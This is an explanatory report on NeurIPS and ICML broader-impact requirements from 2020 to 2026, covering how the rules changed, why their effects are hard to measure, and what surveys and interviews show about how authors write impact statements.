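# Do broader-impact requirements at machine learning conferences change safety practice?

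## What the requirements are and how they were meant to work

Machine learning conferences with broader-impact requirements ask authors to write about how their research could affect society. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, introduced such a requirement for its 2020 meeting, along with an ethics review for papers that worried the technical reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now has a similar requirement. The computer scientists who first argued for the idea expected that having to write about harm would eventually lead researchers to change what they built.

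### How a paper passes through a conference

In machine learning, a conference paper is usually the formal publication of the research. It goes through full peer review, and employers and funders treat acceptance at NeurIPS, ICML or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as a mark of quality. At its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) is even featuring 88 articles that three journals had already accepted, to give them "increased visibility".

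NeurIPS received over 9,400 full submissions in 2020, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, by program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021). In 2025, its main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52 percent, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). A condition that NeurIPS attaches to submission therefore now applies to more than 20,000 papers a year, including the roughly three quarters that will be rejected.

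In 2026 authors submitted an anonymous paper to NeurIPS of at most nine pages, plus references, appendices and a checklist. Reviewers read and scored it between 29 May and 25 June, overseen by an area chair, a researcher who manages the reviewing of a batch of papers. NeurIPS released the reviews on 22 July and gave authors until 27 July to write a first response. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair discussed it for another week without the authors. The area chair and a more senior colleague decided whether to accept the paper, under the program chairs, who run the whole process.

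During these weeks, neither NeurIPS nor ICML lets authors upload a revised manuscript. NeurIPS authors can respond to each review in up to 10,000 characters and may include new results. An author who accepts a criticism about harm can therefore only promise a change. If the paper is accepted, the author can make that change in the "camera-ready" version, the final text prepared for publication. NeurIPS expects authors to update the paper in response to the reviews, while ICML leaves changes to their discretion as long as the essential content stays the same.

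Researchers whose paper is rejected have no obligation to the reviewers and can submit it to the next conference. If they resubmit it to NeurIPS, NeurIPS instructs the new reviewers not to look for the old reviews, because those could reveal who wrote the paper.

### The three instruments

An impact statement is a passage in a paper about the work's possible consequences for society. NeurIPS made one compulsory in 2020, calling it a "broader impact" statement. Authors could write that a discussion of impact did not apply if their paper was very theoretical (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). A statement that contains only that declaration is an opt-out. ICML requires a statement from every author but offers a standard sentence that authors may copy word for word if the implications of their work are already familiar.

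The paper checklist, which NeurIPS introduced in 2021, is a list of questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact that authors answer when they submit. For example, authors state whether they described the limitations of their work and whether they included the code and data needed to reproduce the main results. They answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and can add a short justification and a pointer to the relevant section. Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that the aim was for authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the limits and possible harms of their work. A "no" is not in itself a ground for rejection, and the chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward candour. A "yes" to a question about harms means only that the paper discusses them somewhere, whether or not the discussion is any good.

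Ethics review, by contrast, begins when a technical reviewer or area chair flags a paper for a possible ethical problem. People with expertise in ethics, law or a related field then give it an additional review. The 2026 NeurIPS review form lists eight kinds of concern for which a reviewer can seek this advice, including research on human subjects, privacy, discrimination, and safety and security. Reviewers should take clear violations to the area chair instead, so ethics reviewers get the uncertain cases. Each ethics reviewer handles up to five papers, comments on risks and recommends ways to reduce harm, but has no power over acceptance. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserves rejection for rare and gross violations of its code of ethics.

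Technical reviewers can act on ethical concerns through their scores. On the NeurIPS scale of one to six, the two highest overall scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. A reviewer who applies this criterion can lower a paper's score without requesting an ethics review, although NeurIPS asks reviewers not to do both over the same concern.

Statements and checklists apply to every submission, whereas ethics review covers only the papers that someone has flagged. Ethics review is also the only one of the three in which a person chosen for relevant expertise replies to the author. Findings about one requirement therefore transfer poorly to the others. The number of harms that authors name in their statements does not show what ethics reviewers can get authors to do, and a high rate of "yes" answers on a checklist shows neither what harms authors name nor what reviewers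 can get them to do.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review in this way reached a wide audience through a blog post of 29 March 2018 from the Future of Computing Academy, a new group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Its twelve authors later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They began by observing that computer scientists routinely justify their work by its benefits to society and leave out the costs. For example, a paper on automation mentions relief from tedious tasks but not the people who earn a living from them. They compared this to a medical literature that described what treatments cure and ignored the side effects.

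As a remedy, they recommended that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They chose peer review because reviewers already decide which work is accepted, and because any reviewer could start with the next paper they were assigned. Researchers should support the harms they name with citations, as they would any other claim. As a generous first test, they suggested counting a harm as "reasonable" if it was relevant to the paper and had received significant press coverage.

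Hecht and colleagues wanted conferences to reject papers for misdescribing their impacts, not for being harmful. A paper on a health-prediction system that left out privacy and discrimination would be rejected much as a paper with a missing control would. Work that was likely to do more harm than good could still be published if it discussed technologies or policies that might offset the damage. They wanted grant proposals to be treated more harshly, since taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They also wanted the profession to penalize researchers who kept choosing harmful projects in hiring, tenure and promotion. This last sanction most directly targets researchers' choice of projects, but no conference controls it.

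In one of their examples of the intended effect, a researcher invents a new system for crowdwork, in which many people do small paid tasks online, often for very low pay. Because she would have to discuss the low pay, she would ideally redesign the system so that it didn't depend on low pay. Failing that, she would name the wage laws or other measures needed alongside the system, and check that it would still be useful if workers were paid more.

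The authors foresaw the main objections. One was that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that researchers predict benefits all the time, so the field already accepts this uncertainty when the predictions are favorable. This is a fair reply for applied work, but it is weaker for a theorem or a general training method, where the claimed benefits may be just as vague as the harms. They also expected some researchers to paste in boilerplate, and argued that even boilerplate would improve on papers that almost never considered harm. Nearly any statement is progress by that measure, but they also expected researchers to change the technologies they create, which boilerplate does not help them do.

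In 2020, NeurIPS adopted a milder version of what Hecht and colleagues had proposed. It asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but did not reject papers on the statement alone. Much of the pressure that Hecht and colleagues were counting on was therefore missing from the start.

### What observers hoped for and feared

After the first round, Prunkl and colleagues published an assessment in which they sorted the possible benefits into four categories.

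- Anticipation: researchers know the technical limits of their methods better than outsiders, and may spot risks early enough for regulators to prepare.
- Action: once a risk is known, researchers can look for a fix or change direction, and governments and companies can respond too.
- Reflection: the exercise might, over the years, produce a generation of researchers who are used to thinking about consequences and who steer their work accordingly.
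- Coordination: a large body of statements would reveal where the field agrees about risks and where it does not, and would help experts in other disciplines find problems worth studying.

Once the statement is public, anticipation and coordination depend on readers and require nothing further from the author. Action by researchers and the long-run form of reflection require a change in the work itself.

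The same article has a longer list of ways the requirement could go wrong. Statements might be uninformative, biased or speculative. Asking people without the relevant training to assess social consequences in a few paragraphs could trivialise ethics, just as asking ethicists to state whether an algorithm is feasible would trivialise computer science. A reassuring statement could give its author and readers a false sense of security. Researchers might come to resent the subject or divide over it along political and institutional lines. A section at the end of a finished paper could also make ethics look like a box to tick.

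Some of these failures have obvious causes. Working on the statement takes time away from the paper just before a deadline and barely affects the chance of acceptance. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to want employees to play down certain risks. Guidance helps only up to a point, because overly prescriptive instructions encourage boilerplate, while people struggle to know what to write if the instructions are too loose.

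Prunkl and colleagues also complained that NeurIPS had never explained precisely what the statements were for. It might have wanted to raise awareness, gather forecasts, screen out unethical work, or some mixture of these. They pointed out that without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether the requirement is meeting its aims.

### From the rule to the next project

If the requirement is to change practice, its influence has to travel through a series of steps.

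| Step | What has to happen | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The conference sets a requirement and authors take notice | The published rule |
| Reflection | Authors think about harms they would otherwise have ignored | Very little, except through surveys and interviews |
| Disclosure | Authors name those harms in the paper | The text |
| Reviewer response | A reviewer reads the passage and questions it, or flags the paper | The reviews, where the conference publishes them |
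| Revision | Authors change the paper or the work behind it | Differences between versions |
| Next project | Authors choose or design later research differently | Later papers, though not the reasons for them |

The influence can stop at any of these points, and some steps can happen without the ones before them. For example, authors can name a harm without thinking about it by copying last year's paragraph, or they can think hard about a harm and leave it out because an employer would object.

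Timing is the main structural weakness. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that by the time reviewers first see a submission, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. University ethics boards and funding bodies intervene before the work begins. A conference can still get authors to rewrite a paragraph, run an extra test or withhold a dataset, but it is too late to change the topic. The requirement can affect the choice of topic only in the authors' next project, or when authors know about it in advance and plan for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues had such planning in mind when they built the checklist into the paper template, so that authors would see the questions while still doing the work.

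### Three outcomes, from easy to hard

"Changing safety practice" can mean several things, some of which take much more effort than others. A hypothetical paper on a model that imitates a person's voice from a short recording would be a capability paper, meaning that its main contribution is to let AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply.

Risk disclosure, the outcome that takes the least effort, means naming a possible harm in the paper, whether or not anyone acts on it. For example, researchers might write that criminals could use their model for telephone fraud. Writing this takes a minute, and it may be useful to a bank that reads the paper.

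A safety evaluation or a mitigation comes next. A safety evaluation is a test, reported with results, of whether a model or method can cause harm, fail dangerously or be misused. In this example, the authors might measure how often the imitated voice gets past a bank's speaker-verification system. A mitigation might be an inaudible watermark in the audio. Any count of mitigations has to distinguish building a watermark from proposing one for future work. Running the test or building the watermark can take weeks.

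The hardest change is in what people choose to study. The group might drop voice imitation or switch to detecting fake audio. A researcher who makes such a change can lose a line of work, along with the funding and reputation that go with it.

Conference requirements follow roughly the same order. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors have a duty to make a reasonable effort to identify risks, but are only strongly encouraged to propose mitigations where feasible. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal and has a few other prohibitions, but otherwise largely leaves the choice of subject to researchers. The rules would plausibly affect disclosure most, since disclosure is most of what they require.

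### Why cause is hard to show

If NeurIPS papers named many more harms in 2025 than in 2019, the requirement might be the reason, but so might many other things that happened in between.

NeurIPS applied the 2020 rule to all submissions at once. If it had asked a random half of authors for a statement, the difference between the two halves would have given a fair estimate of the requirement's effect. Conferences can run such trials. NeurIPS planned one for 2026, in which each reviewer could use a language model on some papers but not on others. Without a trial of the impact requirement, its effect can only be estimated by comparing years or conferences.

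Comparing papers across years or conferences does not clearly isolate the requirement's effect. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring the impact statement, narrowed it to negative effects, and gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the 2020 and 2021 papers. There is also no unaffected conference to serve as a control. NeurIPS (2021) named ICLR, the vision conference CVPR, and the language conferences ACL and EMNLP as venues that had taken their own steps, and many researchers submit to more than one of these conferences.

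Meanwhile, public concern about AI was rising. Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* linked the new urgency to the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which drew attention to discriminatory surveillance. Researchers also faced new legal obligations. The first prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect in February 2025, and ICML now makes authors responsible for complying with the Act. Researchers who became more careful in these years had many reasons to besides the conference requirements.

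Missing papers are a further difficulty. Nishi and colleagues explain that, of the three big conferences, only ICLR publishes all its submissions. NeurIPS and ICML make a rejected paper public only if its authors agree. A study of the NeurIPS proceedings therefore covers only the roughly one quarter of submissions that were accepted. It can't be used to determine whether rejected papers had weaker statements, or whether statements changed after reviewers objected. ICML has begun to publish the submitted version of each accepted paper beside the final one, which will at least make revisions visible. Projects that researchers abandoned, or never started because they expected objections, leave no paper at all. If the rules strongly affected which research people chose to do, studies of papers would miss part of that effect.

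Finally, text is much easier to observe than conduct. Anyone can search thousands of papers for a heading or a phrase. Finding out whether a rule led authors to get consent, restrict access to a model or run a test requires reading methods closely and asking people, who may give flattering accounts of themselves. In the 2024 study *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, NeurIPS authors tried an AI tool that checked their checklist answers. In a survey, 35 respondents described specific modifications, but the researchers warned that changes in the papers "cannot be causally attributed" to the tool. Comparing two versions of a paper has the same limit, because the manuscripts would look the same whether an author added a safety test because a reviewer asked for it or because a new colleague wanted one anyway.

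## How the NeurIPS and ICML rules have changed since 2020

NeurIPS required a separate section on broader impact only in 2020. It then switched to a checklist and let authors decide where in the paper to discuss harms. In 2023 ICML had guidelines adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, but in 2024 it began requiring a separate impact statement.

### NeurIPS 2020: a compulsory section

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every paper to include a discussion of how the research might affect society, along with any ethical questions it raised, and to cover both positive and negative outcomes. The only reason the program chairs gave was "to provide a balanced perspective". The section went on extra pages before the references, so it did not count toward the eight-page limit for the paper's content.

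In 2020, NeurIPS changed its plan for who would read the broader-impact section. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reported that communications chair Michael Littman first said the section would appear only in the final versions of papers, so as not to compromise anonymous reviewing. NeurIPS (2020) later told authors in an FAQ to include it in their submissions as well, so reviewers could question it before the acceptance decision.

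The FAQ also made the requirement easy to meet. For theoretical work, NeurIPS supplied a sentence that authors could use to opt out: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For applied work, it supplied a template with blanks for a benefit, a possible harm and the result of a system failure. It referred authors who wanted more help to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues and to a blog post from the Centre for Governance of AI, a research group.

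The call and the FAQ seem to conflict on sanctions. In the call, the chairs reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Their examples were work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. In the FAQ, NeurIPS said it would not reject a submission solely because of its broader impact section.

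The call and the FAQ can both be true because the call concerned the research and the FAQ concerned the description of it. The chairs could reject harmful research even if its impact statement was thorough, but they could not reject an otherwise acceptable paper for a thin statement. NeurIPS did not say what reviewers should do about an inadequate statement, and neither document named a penalty for omitting it. Being candid may even have been riskier, since describing a serious harm gave reviewers a reason to flag the paper.

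Littman also told VentureBeat that NeurIPS would accept a flagged paper only if the ethics reviewers assessed it positively, which would have given them a veto. In the following year's call, NeurIPS ruled out such a veto and left rejection on ethical grounds to the program chairs.

### NeurIPS 2021: a checklist instead

The 2021 NeurIPS program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, dropped the compulsory broader-impact section after considering a survey of 2020 authors, a workshop on broader impacts and conversations with researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist to provide that guidance, and gave authors more flexibility by no longer requiring a section with a fixed title. They drew questions from several sources, including an existing reproducibility checklist, and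 had volunteers try the new checklist on their own papers.

NeurIPS (2021) let authors discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, such as the introduction, the conclusion or a separate section. The discussion now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They explained in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2021) that authors needed the space to address the checklist questions. The FAQ also allowed authors to put the discussion in the supplementary material "if appropriate", which seems to conflict with the page-limit rule.

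In 2020, a paragraph on misuse took no space from the rest of the paper, but from 2021 it used room that authors could otherwise give to experiments and proofs. Beygelzimer and colleagues encouraged authors to give societal impacts priority on the extra ninth page, though authors could still fill it with results.

The checklist went after the references and did not count toward the page limit. NeurIPS warned that it might reject papers without considering their merits if they failed to meet its submission requirements. Leaving out the checklist was therefore riskier than including it and answering "no" to the question about harm, since the chairs had told authors that some "no" answers were acceptable. The chairs encouraged authors to print the checklist as an appendix to accepted papers but did not require it, so a reader of the published paper might never learn that the authors had answered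 "no".

NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines for the first time in 2021. The year before, it had shared guidelines with its ethics reviewers but had not told authors publicly what those reviewers would treat as a problem. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) presented the new guidelines as a response to requests for more structure and transparency. It cited Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), who had analysed a sample of the 2020 statements, and Prunkl and colleagues. The guidelines covered both the possible effects of the research on society, such as injury or environmental damage, and the conduct of the research, including how authors had obtained data about people and whether those people had consented.

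### NeurIPS from 2022 to 2026: a Code of Ethics and new questions

The 2022 rules for authors were nearly the same. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2022) kept the checklist and the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS (2022) repeated that papers did not need a section titled "broader impacts". But NeurIPS no longer banned revisions during the discussion period. Authors could now show reviewers a rewritten passage about harm instead of only promising one, although reviewers did not have to read it.

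NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023). Reviewing began on 14 June (NeurIPS, 2023), so authors had little time to change that year's research in response. The conference expected authors who identified negative impacts to discuss how to mitigate them as well (NeurIPS, *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, 2023).

NeurIPS (2023) also changed the flagging form. It added a category for papers that failed to comply with the Code, removed the option "I don't know", and required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern.

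The version of the Code in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook covers harms from the research process, harms to society and measures to reduce them. Some of its duties are specific. For example, researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate and should stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment. On societal harm, NeurIPS mostly asks researchers to "consider" or "communicate" a risk. It goes further on security, where researchers who see a risk of vulnerabilities or serious accidents should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protections, although a recommendation alone is enough to meet that duty.

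The Code's closest thing to a required safety evaluation is its rule that contributors should inspect models and datasets for bias against people of a certain gender, race or other protected characteristic. It has no equivalent rule on testing whether a model helps people commit fraud or build weapons, though NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether such harm is foreseeable.

The Code has much stronger sanctions than the 2020 rules did. NeurIPS can investigate a paper even after publication. It can revoke the paper's publication status, inform the authors' institutions, share the authors' identities with other conferences and impose sanctions on their future participation. These penalties are for violations of the Code, and NeurIPS does not list a weak discussion of impact as one.

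According to NeurIPS, the Code informs the checklist, which sets more concrete requirements for what authors must communicate. The current checklist, printed at the end of the statistics paper *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026), has sixteen questions. They include whether the research conforms to the Code (Question 9) and whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed" (Question 10). Question 10 restores positive impacts, which the 2021 checklist had left out.

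Under the guidance for question 10, authors need to point out a harm only if there is a "direct path" to it from their work. A paper on a better image generator might need to mention deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or video of real people. A paper on a general method for training neural networks faster need not, even though someone could use the method to train a deepfake model. Authors should consider harms from correct use, from errors and from misuse. They "could also" discuss mitigations, a weaker request than the one in the 2023 reviewer guidelines.

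Question 11 covers "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Of the checklist questions, it comes closest to addressing a change in safety practice because it concerns steps authors have taken, such as restricting access or adding a safety filter, but it applies only to risky releases. NeurIPS adds that providing effective safeguards is difficult and that many papers do not need them.

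Xu and colleagues, for example, answered both questions for a paper far from any application. They answered "no" on broader impacts, noting that they had briefly discussed a benefit but had not addressed negative impacts. NeurIPS asks authors who answer "no" to explain why, but Xu and colleagues did not say why they left out negative impacts. They answered "n/a" on safeguards because they saw no risks that called for any.

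NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will not look kindly on answering "no" when asked whether the abstract matches the results, or whether an experimental paper gives enough information to reproduce its main findings, but its guidance on broader impacts has no such warning. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS again tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and encourages them to point out critical points that authors have missed.

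NeurIPS calls the checklist mandatory and may reject papers that don't meet its submission requirements. According to *Paper information checklist*, an undated copy of the conference's guidelines, papers without the checklist face desk rejection, which means rejection without review. By 2025, NeurIPS also required the checklist in the final PDF, so readers can now see the answers for every accepted paper (NeurIPS, 2025). The discussion of harm still has to fit within the page limit, which remains nine pages for submissions and ten for accepted papers.

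### ICML: from guidelines to a compulsory statement

ICML adapted the NeurIPS 2022 checklist for its 2023 paper guidelines. It asked authors whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts" and gave disinformation, privacy and fairness as examples. ICML told authors to check their papers against the list and reviewers to consider it in their evaluations. The guidelines did not mention a separate impact statement.

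ICML made the impact statement compulsory with its 2024 conference. In *ICML 2024*, Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023) listed it among the new elements of the process, together with ICML's first ethics review committee. They wanted to bring ICML closer to the practice at NeurIPS and ICLR. By then NeurIPS had not had a compulsory section for three years, so ICML was copying the NeurIPS rule of 2020.

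In its 2024 call for papers, ICML required a separate section at the end of the paper, before the references and outside the eight-page limit. It covers the same topics as the NeurIPS section of 2020, in nearly the same words. The call also introduced a standard sentence that authors may copy, which states that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

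ICML encouraged authors to think before using the sentence, because their choice would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper. It also warned that it would reject without review any paper that did not conform to its policies, which appears to include papers with no statement. It treated poor statements more mildly, asking 2024 reviewers to make constructive suggestions if authors had not adequately addressed negative impacts, and to reward openness about them.

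The ICML 2026 call for papers has the same requirement and standard sentence, apart from a grammar correction. ICML still refers authors to a guide written for NeurIPS 2020. As at NeurIPS, the program chairs decide whether to reject a paper on ethical grounds.

Most of the additions are in *Research Ethics*, which, together with a separate peer review policy, replaced ICML's older *Publication Ethics*. ICML now expects authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement. Taken literally, this means many papers could not use the standard sentence alone, since researchers commonly train language and image models on material from the web. ICML also lists eight kinds of system that the EU AI Act bans, such as those that infer emotions in workplaces.

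Other passages limit what authors must do. Authors need not comprehensively address risks from unforeseeable or speculative uses of a general-purpose method. For applications such as hiring algorithms, ICML would "ideally" like an analysis of the bias itself, if feasible and within a reasonable scope. This is a request for a safety evaluation that authors can decline without breaking a rule.

### Which versions can be compared

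| Version | What authors must provide | Counts toward page limit? | What readers of the final paper see | If it is missing or poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A section on positive and negative impacts, or an opt-out | No | The section | No stated penalty if missing; no rejection for a poor section alone |
| NeurIPS 2021 | A checklist with a question on negative impacts | Checklist no, discussion yes | Any discussion; the checklist if authors chose to print it | Possible rejection without review if the checklist is missing; "no" acceptable |
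| NeurIPS 2022 | As in 2021 | As in 2021 | Any discussion | As in 2021 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | A checklist, under a new Code of Ethics; discussion of harms and mitigations expected | Discussion yes | Any discussion | Possible ethics flag |
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist with questions on positive and negative impacts and on safeguards | Checklist no, discussion yes | Any discussion and the checklist | Possible rejection without review if the checklist is missing; "no" typically acceptable |
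| ICML 2023 | No separate statement; guidelines ask about negative impacts | No separate rule | Any discussion | Reviewers may take it into account |
| ICML 2024 | An impact statement; standard sentence allowed | No | The statement | Rejection without review if missing; suggestions from reviewers if poor |
| ICML 2026 | As in 2024, plus copyrighted data where relevant | No | The statement, in both submitted and final versions | Rejection without review if missing; possible ethics flag |

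NeurIPS began requiring all authors to write a broader-impact section in 2020, which allows a fairly simple comparison with 2019, when there was no such requirement. The comparison can show how much text the rule produced and which harms authors named, but it cannot separate the rule's effects from those of the ethics review that began in the same year.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* lists simultaneous changes that make the move from 2020 to 2021 much harder to interpret. Counting headings would also exaggerate any fall in disclosure, because the 2020 discussions have their own heading, while the 2021 discussions could be anywhere in the paper.

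Authors' obligations barely changed between 2021 and 2022, so comparing papers from those two years gives a rough idea of how much disclosure shifts without a new rule. A change of similar size in another year would be weak evidence that a rule had worked.

The 2023 changes to the flagging form make it unreliable to compare the kinds of concern reviewers raised that year with those raised in 2022. Main-track reviewers had to name an area of concern when they flagged a paper in 2023, which had been optional the year before. That requirement alone could have raised the counts in most areas.

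Checklist answers are also hard to track over time. Studies of the published 2021 papers can use only the answers that authors chose to print, and those authors may have been unusually conscientious. Studies of the 2025 and 2026 papers do not have this problem.

ICML offers the best test of a compulsory statement. Its paper guidelines had the same text in 2023 and 2024, so the statement was the main change in what authors had to write about impact. Ethics review was also new in 2024 and may have made some authors more careful. NeurIPS papers from the same years are a partial check, because their authors had no compulsory section. If NeurIPS authors became just as much more forthcoming, the ICML statement would be a poor explanation, although the new NeurIPS Code complicates the comparison.

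ICML's main requirement, which lets authors copy a general statement, stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, but ICML added a duty concerning copyrighted data. A researcher could test whether authors respond to this more specific instruction by counting how many papers that trained models on such data mentioned it in their statements before and after the change.

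## How authors write the statements and what they think of them

Researchers mostly report writing their impact statements without outside help, close to the deadline and in under two hours. This evidence is self-reported and comes from a small survey of 2020 authors and two later sets of interviews.

### Who wrote the first statements

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, ran an anonymous online survey about the new NeurIPS requirement. They circulated it through Slack groups, email lists and social media, and 50 people responded. Most were academics, and graduate students were the largest group. Thirty-seven respondents (74 percent) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, a tiny fraction of the conference's authors. Respondents had volunteered, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether they resembled NeurIPS authors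 in general, so the survey's percentages are a poor guide to NeurIPS as a whole.

Among the submitters, 83.8 percent (31 people) wrote the statement without help from outside their group of co-authors. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it. Just under half spent less than one hour, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). Almost half said the statement was not challenging to prepare. Some theorists found it hard because their work was so far from any application that they felt they were speculating. Other respondents saw the statement as a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously.

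A few teams put in far more work. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the contributions section of OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 credited particular people with analysing fairness, threats and ethical impacts.

Most authors had little reason to put much effort into their statements. More than 75 percent of the submitters Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed believed that the statements played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43.2 percent were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate. Abuhamad and Rheault found this surprising, but authors who don't expect their statement to be judged have little reason to worry about whether it is adequate. Most of those who spent less than an hour on their statement had their papers accepted. Authors who sought help seemed to have fewer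 rejections, but only about six authors did so.

These answers show what authors believed about reviewers, who may have read the statements closely. But the effort authors put in depends on that belief, even if it is wrong.

### What authors thought of the requirement

Of the respondents, 56 percent thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement and 44 percent thought it was right. Researchers in the early and middle stages of their careers were more favorable than students and senior researchers. Disliking the framing did not necessarily mean opposing the requirement, since some respondents simply found the phrase "too broad" or felt unqualified to assess the consequences of their work.

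One supporter wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". A critic wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another respondent admitted they had not been "particularly rigorous about it".

When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92 percent of respondents chose examples of impact statements, and guidelines came second. However, one respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma with time" because authors could look at previous years' papers for inspiration.

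NeurIPS also surveyed its 2020 authors. Beygelzimer and colleagues cited the survey when they announced the checklist, but gave no response rate or percentages. They reported that authors wanted guidance and flexibility. The first fits the demand for examples. The second is harder to interpret, because authors could have wanted to discuss harm where it arose in the paper or to write less about it.

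### When researchers think about harm

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from ten North American research universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 did applied research, and nine worked mainly in AI or a related area. All said that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none.

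The researchers considered the consequences of their work when they had to write about them, such as in a grant application, an application to a university ethics board or a conference ethics statement. Otherwise the subject came up by chance, for instance when a colleague raised a doubt in a lab meeting.

Participants blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of any method for anticipating harm. Some assumed somebody else was checking. Several relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules bar these boards from considering a project's effects on society. Others thought their work was too far from a finished product to hurt anyone, or that research meant to do good needed less scrutiny.

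Do and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated their concern, since few people would tell an interviewer that ethics is unimportant. The agreement among all 20 participants is therefore weak evidence of what they value. Their admission that they rarely act on this concern is more believable because it is unflattering.

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) reported a similar pattern among industry researchers in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. They interviewed 25 researchers with experience at technology companies, and 16 said they started considering the impact statement only close to the paper deadline. Wortman Vaughan had been one of the NeurIPS program chairs who introduced the checklist.

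Some of these researchers had thought about possible harms but kept quiet. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had considered how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but did not want to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited about the project. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising possible harms with their managers. A company team may therefore write a bland statement even when some of its members have thought about harms.

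### Is the exercise a formality?

An associate professor told Do and colleagues that many researchers saw impact statements as a formality on the way to publication. Authors spent little time on the statements, doubted whether anyone would read them and tended to leave them to the end, which supports that view.

Defenders reply that even a perfunctory requirement makes researchers think about consequences. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, said in a December 2020 news story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that there was "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things". The interviews by Do and colleagues give this argument some support. If researchers consider consequences only when a form requires it, dropping the conference statement removes one of the few occasions when they do so.

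Deng and colleagues also interviewed two researchers who changed their minds after working through a draft impact assessment with one of their own papers in mind. A computational biologist had thought it unnecessary to worry about malicious use because the government would notice anyone building a bioweapon. A researcher in virtual and augmented reality at a financial technology company had trusted the industry's regulations and the company's own security engineers and lawyers. After the exercise, each identified ways people could misuse the work by accident and agreed that these were worth assessing.

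Questions can also clear up confusion about the task. Twenty-three of the 25 participants confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study subjects. When asked about societal harm, one participant described how the team had protected its subjects' privacy, but recognised the difference once the interviewers explained it.

These researchers had a structured set of questions and an hour-long session with an interviewer who could correct misunderstandings, while NeurIPS authors in 2020 had only a compulsory heading and a short FAQ. The cases are therefore good evidence that guided questions can start reflection, but much weaker evidence that a heading can.

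Short writing times don't prove that authors failed to reflect. A researcher who has worried about surveillance for years could write a thoughtful paragraph in twenty minutes, and another could spend two hours making a vague one sound better. To isolate the requirement's effect, someone would have to know what each author would have thought about without it, which even the authors can only guess. Neither the survey nor the interviews followed the same researchers from before the rule to after it. It is reasonable to conclude that the requirement led some authors to reflect and that many treated it as a small chore, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate the size of either group.

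### Checklists and language models

Checklist answers give some indication of how much effort authors make. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists that EMNLP, a language-processing conference, published for its accepted 2025 papers. The form has 23 questions and draws partly on the NeurIPS checklist. Authors are supposed to explain any "no" answer.

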